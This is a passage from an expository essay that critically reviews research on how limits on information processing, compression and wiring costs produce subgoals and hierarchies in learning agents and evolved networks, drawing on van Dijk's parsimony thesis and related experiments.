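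*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) defines a goal inside a network more strictly. The network must commit to the goal before acting, be able to reach it by different means, and keep it active throughout. The ant's codes partly meet the second condition, since the same code works in different layouts. The metacontroller's switch meets the third by holding the code in place. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has no part that does this. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* points out that it would run out of layers if it had to carry one internal state through a long text.

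### Compression with a frozen predictor and without one

Kobayashi and colleagues next varied β and plotted the information in the codes against the error in predicting actions, which gives a rate-distortion curve. With the frozen predictor, the curve had a sharp corner where a small increase in information greatly reduced the error, and the switches there matched the subgoals. The solution at such a corner is best for a wide range of β, like the plateaus in the shop example, so the result did not depend on a precise choice of β.

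The researchers then let the predictor keep learning alongside the metacontroller, with the same penalty. The corner disappeared, and for most values of β the metacontroller switched only once, at the beginning. In the grid world both networks started untrained, so the lack of pretraining could have caused the failure. But the ant's predictor started with its pretrained weights, which suggests that subgoals can also disappear when a pretrained predictor keeps learning.

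The list of training tasks may explain why. If all 16 are equally common, a single code at the start can identify the whole task in 4 bits. Sending the three subgoals separately takes 2 bits each, or 6 in total, if a code means the same thing wherever it appears. The penalty would then favour the single code, and a predictor that is still being trained can learn to carry out a whole task from it. The frozen predictor pursues one subgoal per code, so the metacontroller has to send three codes.

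The evidence for the corner has some limits. In the frozen case, each pretrained predictor has its own curve, so the researchers chose one predictor at random in each world and used its curve. The metacontroller was also worse at finding the subgoals when the recordings contained more random or inefficient moves.

The codes were still very useful for learning the longer task, which rewarded the agent only at the end. A pretrained predictor choosing single actions at random completes this task about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained a small network to choose a new code whenever the switch opened, and it learned the task. Another version kept the information penalty but had to choose a new code at every step. It started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve within a million episodes. So the penalty was not enough without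 the switch, which the designers had added.

Other systems fix the length of each segment in advance. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) compresses sequences of actions into stacks of codes, arranged from coarse to fine. Every stack covers the same number of actions, so the boundaries between stacks can't show where a subgoal ends.

Networks can also separate things that happen at the same time. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) finds that transformers trained to predict several interacting agents hold a separate belief about each, and that an experimenter can alter each belief separately. Separate beliefs take up far less of the network's width than a joint belief would. For three agents with ten possible states each, a joint belief needs 999 independent probabilities, while separate beliefs need 27 in total. But width is the number of values a layer can hold, not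 the number of bits it uses, and the data already came from separate agents.

### Compressing recorded behaviour

*Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that did find subgoals by compression without a frozen predictor. It addresses a weakness of methods that learn options only by predicting recorded actions. Such methods can predict a recording equally well with one option for the whole recording or a new option for every action, but neither solution helps much with a new task.

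They therefore added a penalty on the length of the message needed to describe each recording as a series of options:

minimise n × H(O), while keeping the prediction error at or below a chosen level

Here n is the average number of options per recording, and H(O) is the entropy of the choice of option. An efficient code uses short labels for common options, so the penalty favours a few options that recur often.

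The simplest test used sequences of coloured frames, with no actions. Each sequence contained six patterns, each made of three frames of one colour. The model predicted the frames about equally well with and without the penalty, but the penalty reduced the average description length from 7.58 nats to 6.34, close to the ideal of 6.32. The model's boundaries also matched the patterns better with the penalty, scoring 0.91 instead of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

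The main test used a 10 by 10 grid in which an agent had to collect objects in a given order. The network learned from 2,000 recordings, each with three objects and no instructions. In the table, precision is the share of the boundaries placed by the network that fell between one object and the next, and recall is the share of the true boundaries that it found. VTA and DDO are earlier methods that learn only by prediction.

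| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| VTA, options last at least three steps | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| DDO, options last at least three steps | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Compression penalty, options last at least three steps | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Without the penalty or a minimum length, the networks started a new option at almost every step. A minimum length alone stopped this, but the networks still put the boundaries in the wrong places. Jiang and colleagues used the same minimum with their own method because training otherwise tended to get stuck on single-action options. The fairest comparison is therefore with VTA under the same minimum, and it suggests that the penalty accounts for most of the improvement.

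When the agent had to collect five objects before earning any reward, only the compressed options led to high returns. For three objects, DDO with the minimum length learned about as quickly, even though its options ended in the wrong places. These options still moved the agent towards objects, so an option can speed up learning without ending at a subgoal.

Here too, the shortest message might describe the whole task at once. If the three objects always differ and every order is equally common, naming them one at a time takes 9.97 bits, and naming all three at once takes 9.49. But naming all three at once requires 720 options instead of 10. Jiang and colleagues' penalty does not include the size of the network that carries out the options, whereas Solway and colleagues' measure covers all the policies. The fixed number of options and the difficulty of learning so many probably ruled out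 using 720. The Google experiments had only 16 training tasks and allowed codes to vary continuously, so one code per task was much easier to learn.

The agent's two levels and the maximum number of options were design choices, while training determined what each option did and when it ended. But the recordings already consisted of trips from one object to the next.

### Specialists with limited information

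Most of the earlier networks learned by trial and error instead of from recordings. InfoBot, for example, identified "decision states", where its actions depended most on the goal, and encouraged an agent to seek out such states when exploring a new environment.

Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*, divided an agent's policy among several small networks, called primitives, without a higher-level policy to choose among them. Each primitive k encodes the state, and Lₖ measures how far its code diverges from a fixed distribution. The primitive that uses more information gets more control:

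cₖ = exp(Lₖ) / Σ exp(Lⱼ)

If one of two primitives uses 2 nats and the other none, the first gets 88 per cent of the control. Each primitive then learns to maximise

E[cₖr] − Lₖ/β₁ − Σ cⱼLⱼ/β₂

The first term is the primitive's share of the reward r. A primitive must use information to earn any reward, and the second term discourages it from doing so where it can't earn much. The last term penalises information use across the whole group and favours an even spread of control. The objective therefore partly rewards a division of labour, so the result cannot be attributed to limited information alone.

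In one test, the researchers trained a simulated ant to walk, made four copies of its policy to use as primitives, and trained the copies together to reach goals in a maze. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Method | 3 possible goals | 10 possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 11% | 4% |
| Option-critic, which learns options by trial and error | 18% | 7% |
| Primitives with a higher-level policy | 21% | 11% |
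| Shared primitives with a separate higher-level policy for each task | 32% | 5% |
| Competing primitives with information penalties | 68% | 40% |

Goyal and colleagues did not compare this system with the same primitives without penalties. That comparison would be awkward, because the amount of information each primitive uses also determines which one acts, so without a penalty any of them could gain control by using more information. The results therefore support the combination of competition and penalties, but don't show how much the penalties contribute.

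In another experiment, four primitives learned to imitate human movements such as walks, jumps and flips, and each was active in fairly distinct groups of states. The primitives specialised but didn't form a hierarchy, because the researchers had deliberately left out the higher level. The system also didn't have to divide a task into subgoals.

Heinke Hihn, Sebastian Gottwald and Daniel Braun kept the higher level in *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems*. Their selector and experts learn by small adjustments under the two penalties of the parallel hierarchy, one for each stage. The resulting division is soft, so several experts can share responsibility for a situation. Hihn and colleagues argue that the two limits enforce an efficient division of labour.

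The selector and the experts are part of the design, and training determines how they divide the problem. Under the theory of parallel hierarchies, if information carried no penalty, a single expert with enough capacity could choose the best action everywhere, and any division that allowed the same actions would be equally good.

### Penalising connections instead of information

A different kind of penalty can produce a hierarchy inside the network. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) simulated the evolution of small neural networks with eight inputs and one output. The main task was a logic problem that a network could solve in three stages. It could check whether both inputs in each of four pairs were on, then whether exactly one pair in each half of the inputs had passed, and finally whether both halves had met that condition. Only the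 final answer counted, so a network could also solve the problem without these steps.

The researchers ran 30 simulations that selected only for correct answers and 30 that also selected for a low connection cost. Each simulation had a population of 1,000 networks and ran for 25,000 generations. The connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, after a program had placed the internal nodes to make this sum as small as possible.

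Both groups eventually performed about equally well, but the networks with a connection cost were significantly more hierarchical and solved the problem in fewer generations. They were also much more likely to contain parts that solved the intermediate steps (p < 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶). Across the networks, the share of intermediate steps solved correlated at 0.96 with the hierarchy score, which measures how unequally the nodes can influence the rest of the network.

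Hierarchical networks also tend to be modular, with dense clusters of connections and few links between them. To separate the two properties, Mengistu and colleagues evolved a third group of networks with a connection cost while selecting against modularity. These networks were about as modular as those without a connection cost (p = 0.23), but significantly more hierarchical (p < 0.00001).

Part of the effect comes from network structure alone. The researchers generated 20,000 untrained random networks for each possible number of connections, and those with fewer connections tended to be more hierarchical. This does not explain why the evolved networks solved the intermediate steps, though. Those steps came from the task, and the problems in all the main tests had them.

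The penalty on a connection depends on its length, not on how much information it carries. Doubling the length quadruples the penalty, even if the connection transmits the same bits. For a given length, the penalty is the same whether the signal varies or never changes.

In the logic problem, the right answer is "true" for 36 of the 256 possible inputs, so every network that solves it has an I(W;A) of 0.59 bits, however it is wired. A penalty on I(W;A) therefore could not favour the hierarchical networks over the others. A penalty on information passing between layers might, because a network that follows the three stages keeps only 3.25 bits after the first stage and 1.91 after the second. Mengistu and colleagues did not test such a penalty.

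Mengistu and colleagues did find that when the problem changed to a related problem, networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted in fewer generations than networks that had evolved without one. Genewein and colleagues had suggested this benefit but could not study it in a model with one fixed task. The advantage held for three pairs of problems, with 900 runs for each group in each pair. The group selected against modularity also adapted faster than networks without a connection cost. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that having fewer connections to adjust could explain some or all of the advantage.

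Changing tasks can also make a network modular without any penalty on its wiring. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* describes experiments in which modules evolved because the overall problem kept changing while its subproblems stayed the same. The effect appeared only at certain rates of change and was absent in some types of network.

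## Is informational pressure enough to explain this organisation?

Networks can become hierarchical under a penalty on wiring, so limiting information is not the only way to produce hierarchy, but it could still be enough by itself. Van Dijk and colleagues end their 2010 paper by calling the parsimony hypothesis "sufficient for the treatment of emergence of sub-goals". That might mean only that the hypothesis is enough for studying how subgoals emerge, but in the thesis Van Dijk makes the stronger claim that minimising information is enough to give rise to subgoals and abstractions. Van Dijk is more cautious in another passage, writing that imposing cognitive constraints "may suffice" to explain or achieve some organisation.

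The main argument that informational pressure is enough is that the simulated agents came to take preferred routes and use a memory even though neither improved their performance. The demands of the task therefore can't explain these habits. Van Dijk proposes that a drive for internal simplicity can produce memory or subgoals first, and that they may turn out to be useful later. This differs from the usual view that agents develop them because the outside world is complicated.

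Getting from this to subgoals inside an agent takes five premises:

1. Processing information uses resources.
2. Agents therefore come close to the least information that their performance requires.
3. An agent at this minimum uses more information about its goal in some places than in others.
4. The places where this use changes sharply are subgoals.
5. These subgoals are part of how the agent works, and not just a pattern that an observer finds in its behaviour.

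The measurements on flies and mice support the first premise fairly well. The second has weaker support, because people in the ellipse experiment got only about 70 per cent of the gain that their information made possible. It is also unclear which minimum an agent should approach, because information passes through several stages. When van Dijk simulated the evolution of sensors, even a sensor compressed as far as the task allowed took in two to three times as much information as the agent's actions reflected, I(W;A). The surplus was useful, since a sensor that had adapted to 7 of 46 possible tasks already allowed nearly optimal behaviour on all of them.

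### An agent with one goal

As the taxi example showed, an agent with only one goal uses no goal information, so it has no subgoals under the theory. Suppose its only task is to fetch a key, unlock a door and leave the building. Under the theory, getting the key isn't a subgoal, however large the penalty on information, although most people would call it one.

A second goal changes this gradually as the agent pursues it more often. Suppose a junction leads to a kitchen and a bedroom. An agent that always goes to the kitchen uses no goal information at the junction. If it goes to the bedroom once in a hundred journeys, it uses 0.08 bits on average, and if it goes there half the time, it uses 1 bit. But it makes the same turn to the kitchen in all three cases.

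Van Dijk could reply that agents with one goal are rare. The thesis argues that any organism that does more than react to stimuli, and switches between coherent patterns of behaviour, must keep some internal representation related to a goal, even the nematode *C. elegans*. That seems plausible, but the number of bits at the junction still depends on how often the agent has each goal, which the modeller chooses in the simulations.

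Goal information can also change in places that few people would call subgoals. Suppose a motorway has eight exits, each equally likely to be a driver's destination. Choosing whether to leave takes 0.54 bits of new goal information at the first exit, rising to 1 bit at the seventh. A driver bound for the eighth exit passes all seven decision points without trying to reach any of them. The fourth premise therefore uses "subgoal" more broadly than usual, to cover places where an agent chooses as well as places it heads for. "Transition point", which the Hertfordshire papers also use, is a better name for both.

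### A world with no landmarks

The third premise fails in a world where every place is alike. One example is a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join, so that an agent walking off the eastern side reappears in the west. If the torus has no walls and all goals are equally likely, no cell differs from any other, so the minimum goal information needed to behave optimally must be the same in every cell.

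On a 7 by 7 torus, the goal information is 1.25 bits. From any cell, 12 of the 48 possible goals lie straight north, south, east or west, and each of these allows only one best move. The other 36 allow two. The policy that uses the least information chooses between those two with equal probability, which makes all four moves equally common overall. It uses 2 bits for each of the 12 goals and 1 bit for each of the 36. An agent that ignored information and broke ties at random would behave the same way. So at full performance, the information penalty doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and goal information is the same in every cell.

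The agent's use of its goal still varies over time. An average journey takes 3.5 steps and reveals 5.58 bits about the goal by the time the agent stops, including 1.25 bits in the first move. But the variation occurs in different cells on different journeys, so no cell stands out as a subgoal.

Below full performance, the symmetry of the world no longer guarantees symmetrical behaviour. Suppose an agent can freely observe its position but can't use any information about its goal. Its best policy is a fixed circuit through every cell, for example repeating six steps east and one step north. This circuit reaches the goal in 24.5 steps on average. No policy that ignores the goal can do better, because the agent can check only one new cell per step. On this circuit, the agent turns north in seven particular cells, although nothing in the world distinguishes them from the others.

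These turning points aren't subgoals, since the agent uses no goal information there. But they show that a limit can create some order by forcing an arbitrary choice. An agent with a little goal information might likewise settle on an arbitrary cell to use it in, and the symmetry of the torus doesn't rule this out.

Van Dijk studied sensor evolution on a 7 by 7 torus and added three randomly placed danger cells, partly to avoid the trivial solutions that the torus's symmetry would allow. So the modeller had to put some structure into the world before the simulation could produce interesting results.

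The opposite test is to keep the structure and remove the penalty on information. In the earlier example of the two bridges and two houses, every successful traveller still uses 1 bit at the fork and 1 bit at the crossroads, so the penalty is unnecessary there. It matters more where several routes are equally good, as in van Dijk's buildings.

### A lookup table with the same behaviour

An agent could store its policy in a table with one row for each combination of cell and goal. For van Dijk's large building, which has roughly 675 cells and as many goals, the table would have about 456,000 rows. At every step, the agent would look up the row for its current cell and goal and draw its move from the probabilities listed there.

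This agent can carry out the most economical policy exactly, so its moves contain the same 1.06 bits of goal information on average, and its map of new goal information has the same peaks. But it reads the full 9.4-bit description of its goal at every step. It never loads one part of the goal and discards another, and nothing in the table represents a doorway as a place to aim for. These measurements therefore can't show that an agent has subgoals inside it.

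Van Dijk and colleagues partly accept this. They say they don't want to imply that an agent must represent its goal explicitly, and they see it as an advantage that their method doesn't depend on any particular implementation. The thesis likewise defines cognition as whatever links sensing to acting. Van Dijk notes that a pain reflex would count as the same processing even if it came from very fast reasoning about every possible outcome. A measure this general can't distinguish an agent that looks up its actions in a table from one that plans them.

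However, the thesis also claims that, inside the agent, goal information enters and leaves a working memory. The best reply to the lookup table objection is that a real working memory may be too small to hold the whole goal. The stage that chooses the move could then receive only the part it currently needs.

That would rule out the table at this stage, but the agent would still have to select the right part of the goal for the current cell, which a second lookup table could do. The limit would then give the agent a changing working memory, with more new content in some places than in others, which is closer to what the thesis describes. But this still wouldn't show that the agent represents the doorway as something to reach.

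Showing that an agent has internal subgoals requires looking inside it or intervening there. The experiments on the simulated ant changed a code inside the network and checked whether the ant headed for a different colour. Van Dijk cites recordings of goal-related activity in the brains of people and monkeys. These support the idea that the brain has goals, but not that it divides them at informational peaks.

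### What the modeller supplies

In van Dijk's view, informational pressure alone is not enough. The final chapter of the thesis argues that an agent's self-organisation can only stem from the organisation of its environment, its goals and its embodiment (the body with which it senses and acts). The limit on information processing forces the agent to use that organisation, which then shows up in its decisions.

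On this reading, a limit on information is enough to organise behaviour if the world is structured and the goals are varied. The simulations support this for preferred routes and for the use of memory, because both disappear when the penalty is removed. This is a much weaker claim than that the limit is enough to explain the organisation. None of an agent's subgoals could be predicted from the limit alone, without knowing the floor plan or the goals.

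The modeller also supplies parts of the agent. Layering can't reduce the total information in a single decision, so the modeller has to add the layers and then either limit the information in each one or penalise it less in one of them. When the agent compresses its goals, the modeller sets the maximum number of groups. In the shop example, the utilities already contained the categories.

The thesis suggests choosing the number of layers with the same test of capacity use that van Dijk applied to groups of goals. With four coarse options, the second layer could have carried 2 bits but used only just over half of that, so a different number of layers might fit better. The thesis also suggests penalising the information that passes from one layer to the next and finding the arrangement with the lowest total penalty. The number of layers would then be a result of the model, though it would depend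 on the relative sizes of the penalties. The thesis leaves open how many subgoals are best and whether its abstractions fit together into a hierarchy.

The set of goals is harder to specify without relying on the modeller's choices. A biologist could in principle record how often an animal seeks food, water or shelter, and use those frequencies to weight the goals. Treating every cell as an equally likely goal is convenient, but most animals seek out the place where they eat more often than the middle of an empty floor.

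### Objections to counting bits

Even in a suitable world, mutual information may be the wrong quantity to limit. Suppose an agent sees a row of 20 lamps, each on or off at random. In one task, it presses the left button if the first lamp is on and the right button otherwise. In another, it presses left if the number of lit lamps is even and right otherwise. I(W;A) is 1 bit in both tasks, but the agent needs to check only one lamp in the first, while in the second it has to check all 20 and keep track of the count.

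Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They describe mutual information as a lower bound for any implementation, and say that a less efficient implementation should have a higher penalty per bit. This works if one penalty fits everything the agent does. In the lamp example, the same agent would need two different penalties, depending on the task, and the theory provides no way to find them.

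The number of bits also depends on how often each situation occurs. The corridor agent that always walks towards the goal uses 1 bit if it starts at each end equally often. If it starts at the west end nine times in ten, it uses 0.47 bits, although it follows the same rule. This could be reasonable as a measure of long-run energy use, because an animal may find a familiar situation easier to handle. But it is misleading as a measure of the equipment the agent needs, since the agent must still be able to cope with starting at the east end.

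Genewein and colleagues take the frequencies of states as given. Van Dijk sometimes calculates them from the agent's own movements, which is more consistent but still requires choosing starting points and goals.

Another difficulty is that approaching Shannon's minimum generally requires encoding many decisions together, but an agent has to make its next move now. On the torus, an agent could ask yes-or-no questions about whether its goal is to the east, then the west, then the north. It would move in that direction at the first yes, or south if all three answers were no. This takes 1.69 questions per move on average, the fewest possible when every move has to be a best move, compared with Shannon's minimum of 1.25 bits.

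The mechanism changes the agent's behaviour as well as the total. To ask fewer questions, this agent always goes east or west until it is in line with its goal, then north or south. The agent that minimises mutual information instead chooses between the two directions at random, with equal odds. So on the torus, a penalty on the number of questions would produce preferred routes, whereas the informational penalty produced none at full performance.

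The sampling process that Genewein and colleagues use to justify their measure is a partial reply to these objections, because its effort rises with the number of bits. The agent accepts each candidate action that it draws from its default with probability

exp(β(U(w,a) − T))

Here T is an aspiration level, which must be at least as high as the best available utility. The average number of draws is

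exp(βT) / Z(w)

and this is never less than the exponential of the divergence, measured in nats.

On the torus, this bound is close to the actual effort. An agent that draws moves at random until it finds a best one needs 4 draws on average if the goal is directly in line with one of the moves, and 2 otherwise. The overall average is 2.5 draws, and the 1.25 bits give a lower bound of 2.38. For an agent of this kind, a map of goal information in a building would also roughly show where decisions take the most work.

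The reply is only partial because the number of draws also depends on T. The corridor agent that goes the right way nine times in ten needs 1.8 draws if T equals the best utility of 1. If it sets T at 2, perhaps because it doesn't know what the best utility is, it needs about 16 draws, even though its behaviour and its 0.53 bits of information stay the same.

Each draw also requires the agent to judge how good a candidate is for its current goal. In a building, that can mean working out the rest of the route, which is the effort that planning-cost theories count. Sampling also has no bearing on the fifth premise, because the agent draws one move at a time and never has to represent a subgoal.

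Van Dijk ends the thesis with a broader hypothesis that avoids some of these problems, which is that researchers should consider all the properties of the decision-making system, including its limits on energy, time and space as well as information. I find this more convincing than the claim about information alone. But it predicts less, because different limits can favour different behaviour, as the coin and the yes-or-no questions do on the torus.

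### Starting from the goal

In all the models so far, the modeller first decides what counts as a state, then adds goals, and then asks which states the agent can treat alike. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) instead starts with the goal and derives the states from it.

In this theory, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the agent ranks equally belong to the same "telic" state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. The theory does not assume an underlying list of true states that the agent simplifies.

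Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, describe someone who can take any of six routes to a park. If the person only wants to reach the park, all six routes belong to one telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one state and the rest form another. The paper traces the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the seventh century, who argued that people group things by the purposes they serve. On this view, a thirsty person calls various objects "cups" because they can all be used for drinking, not because they are alike in themselves.

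If this is right, some abstraction arises without any limit on information. The walker lumps the six routes together because the differences don't matter, as Genewein's animal did with the three large cats. An agent with unlimited capacity could ignore these differences without harm, but it could also go on noticing which route it took. Information parsimony can give it a reason to ignore them, by penalising the information needed to tell the routes apart.

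The telic account also raises a problem for van Dijk's measure. I(G;A|W) measures how much information the goal gives about the action once the state is known. If the goal determines what the states are, as the telic account holds, there is no fixed W to hold constant while the goal varies. Van Dijk's grid worlds avoid this problem only because the modeller lists the cells in advance.

The telic theory also takes some things as given. Amir and colleagues concede in the 2023 paper that their approach "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining observations and actions, which they assume. The environment matters too, because it determines which experiences are possible. A modeller who starts from goals therefore still has to supply some things, though different ones.

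Their evidence so far is limited. In the 2023 paper, they analysed an experiment in which rats smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. They looked for the mixture of preferences that best matched each rat's choices. Compared with simulated rats that chose at random, the real rats gave significantly more weight to short delays and large amounts, but not to one side over the other. This shows that the method can recover sensible preferences from behaviour, but it doesn't test whether rats build their states out of goals, since a standard model with fixed states would also predict that they prefer more sugar sooner.

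Limited capacity enters the theory later. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, ask whether an agent can reach every telic state by changing its policy in small steps. They limit how far each new policy can diverge from the old one. If a desirable state is too far away, their algorithm inserts an intermediate state at the edge of what the agent can reach. The agent first moves to a policy in that state, makes that policy its new default, and continues from there.

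They illustrate this with a random walker that takes 30 steps along a line. Its goal is to finish near position 2 and avoid the area around −2. Its default steps average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and it can depart from this default by at most 1 bit per step. When the target moves from 2 to 2.5, they report that the walker can no longer reach it directly, so the algorithm adds an intermediate state.

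The formulas printed with the example don't support this result. A policy whose steps average 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.7 ends in the new target area 19 per cent of the time and in the area to avoid 6 per cent of the time. That difference exceeds the required 10 points, and the policy departs from the default by only 0.16 bits per step. So the walker doesn't need the intermediate state, although the algorithm could still be useful for a target that really is out of reach.

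The 2025 paper applies the same idea to the choice of goals. At the start of a chess game, checkmate is too distant to guide a player who can plan only a few moves ahead, so controlling the centre is a more useful goal. Here a capacity limit can give an agent an intermediate aim even if winning is its only final goal, whereas van Dijk's measure finds no subgoals for an agent with one goal. But the telic algorithm limits how far the agent can change its policy at once, not how much information it uses for each action.
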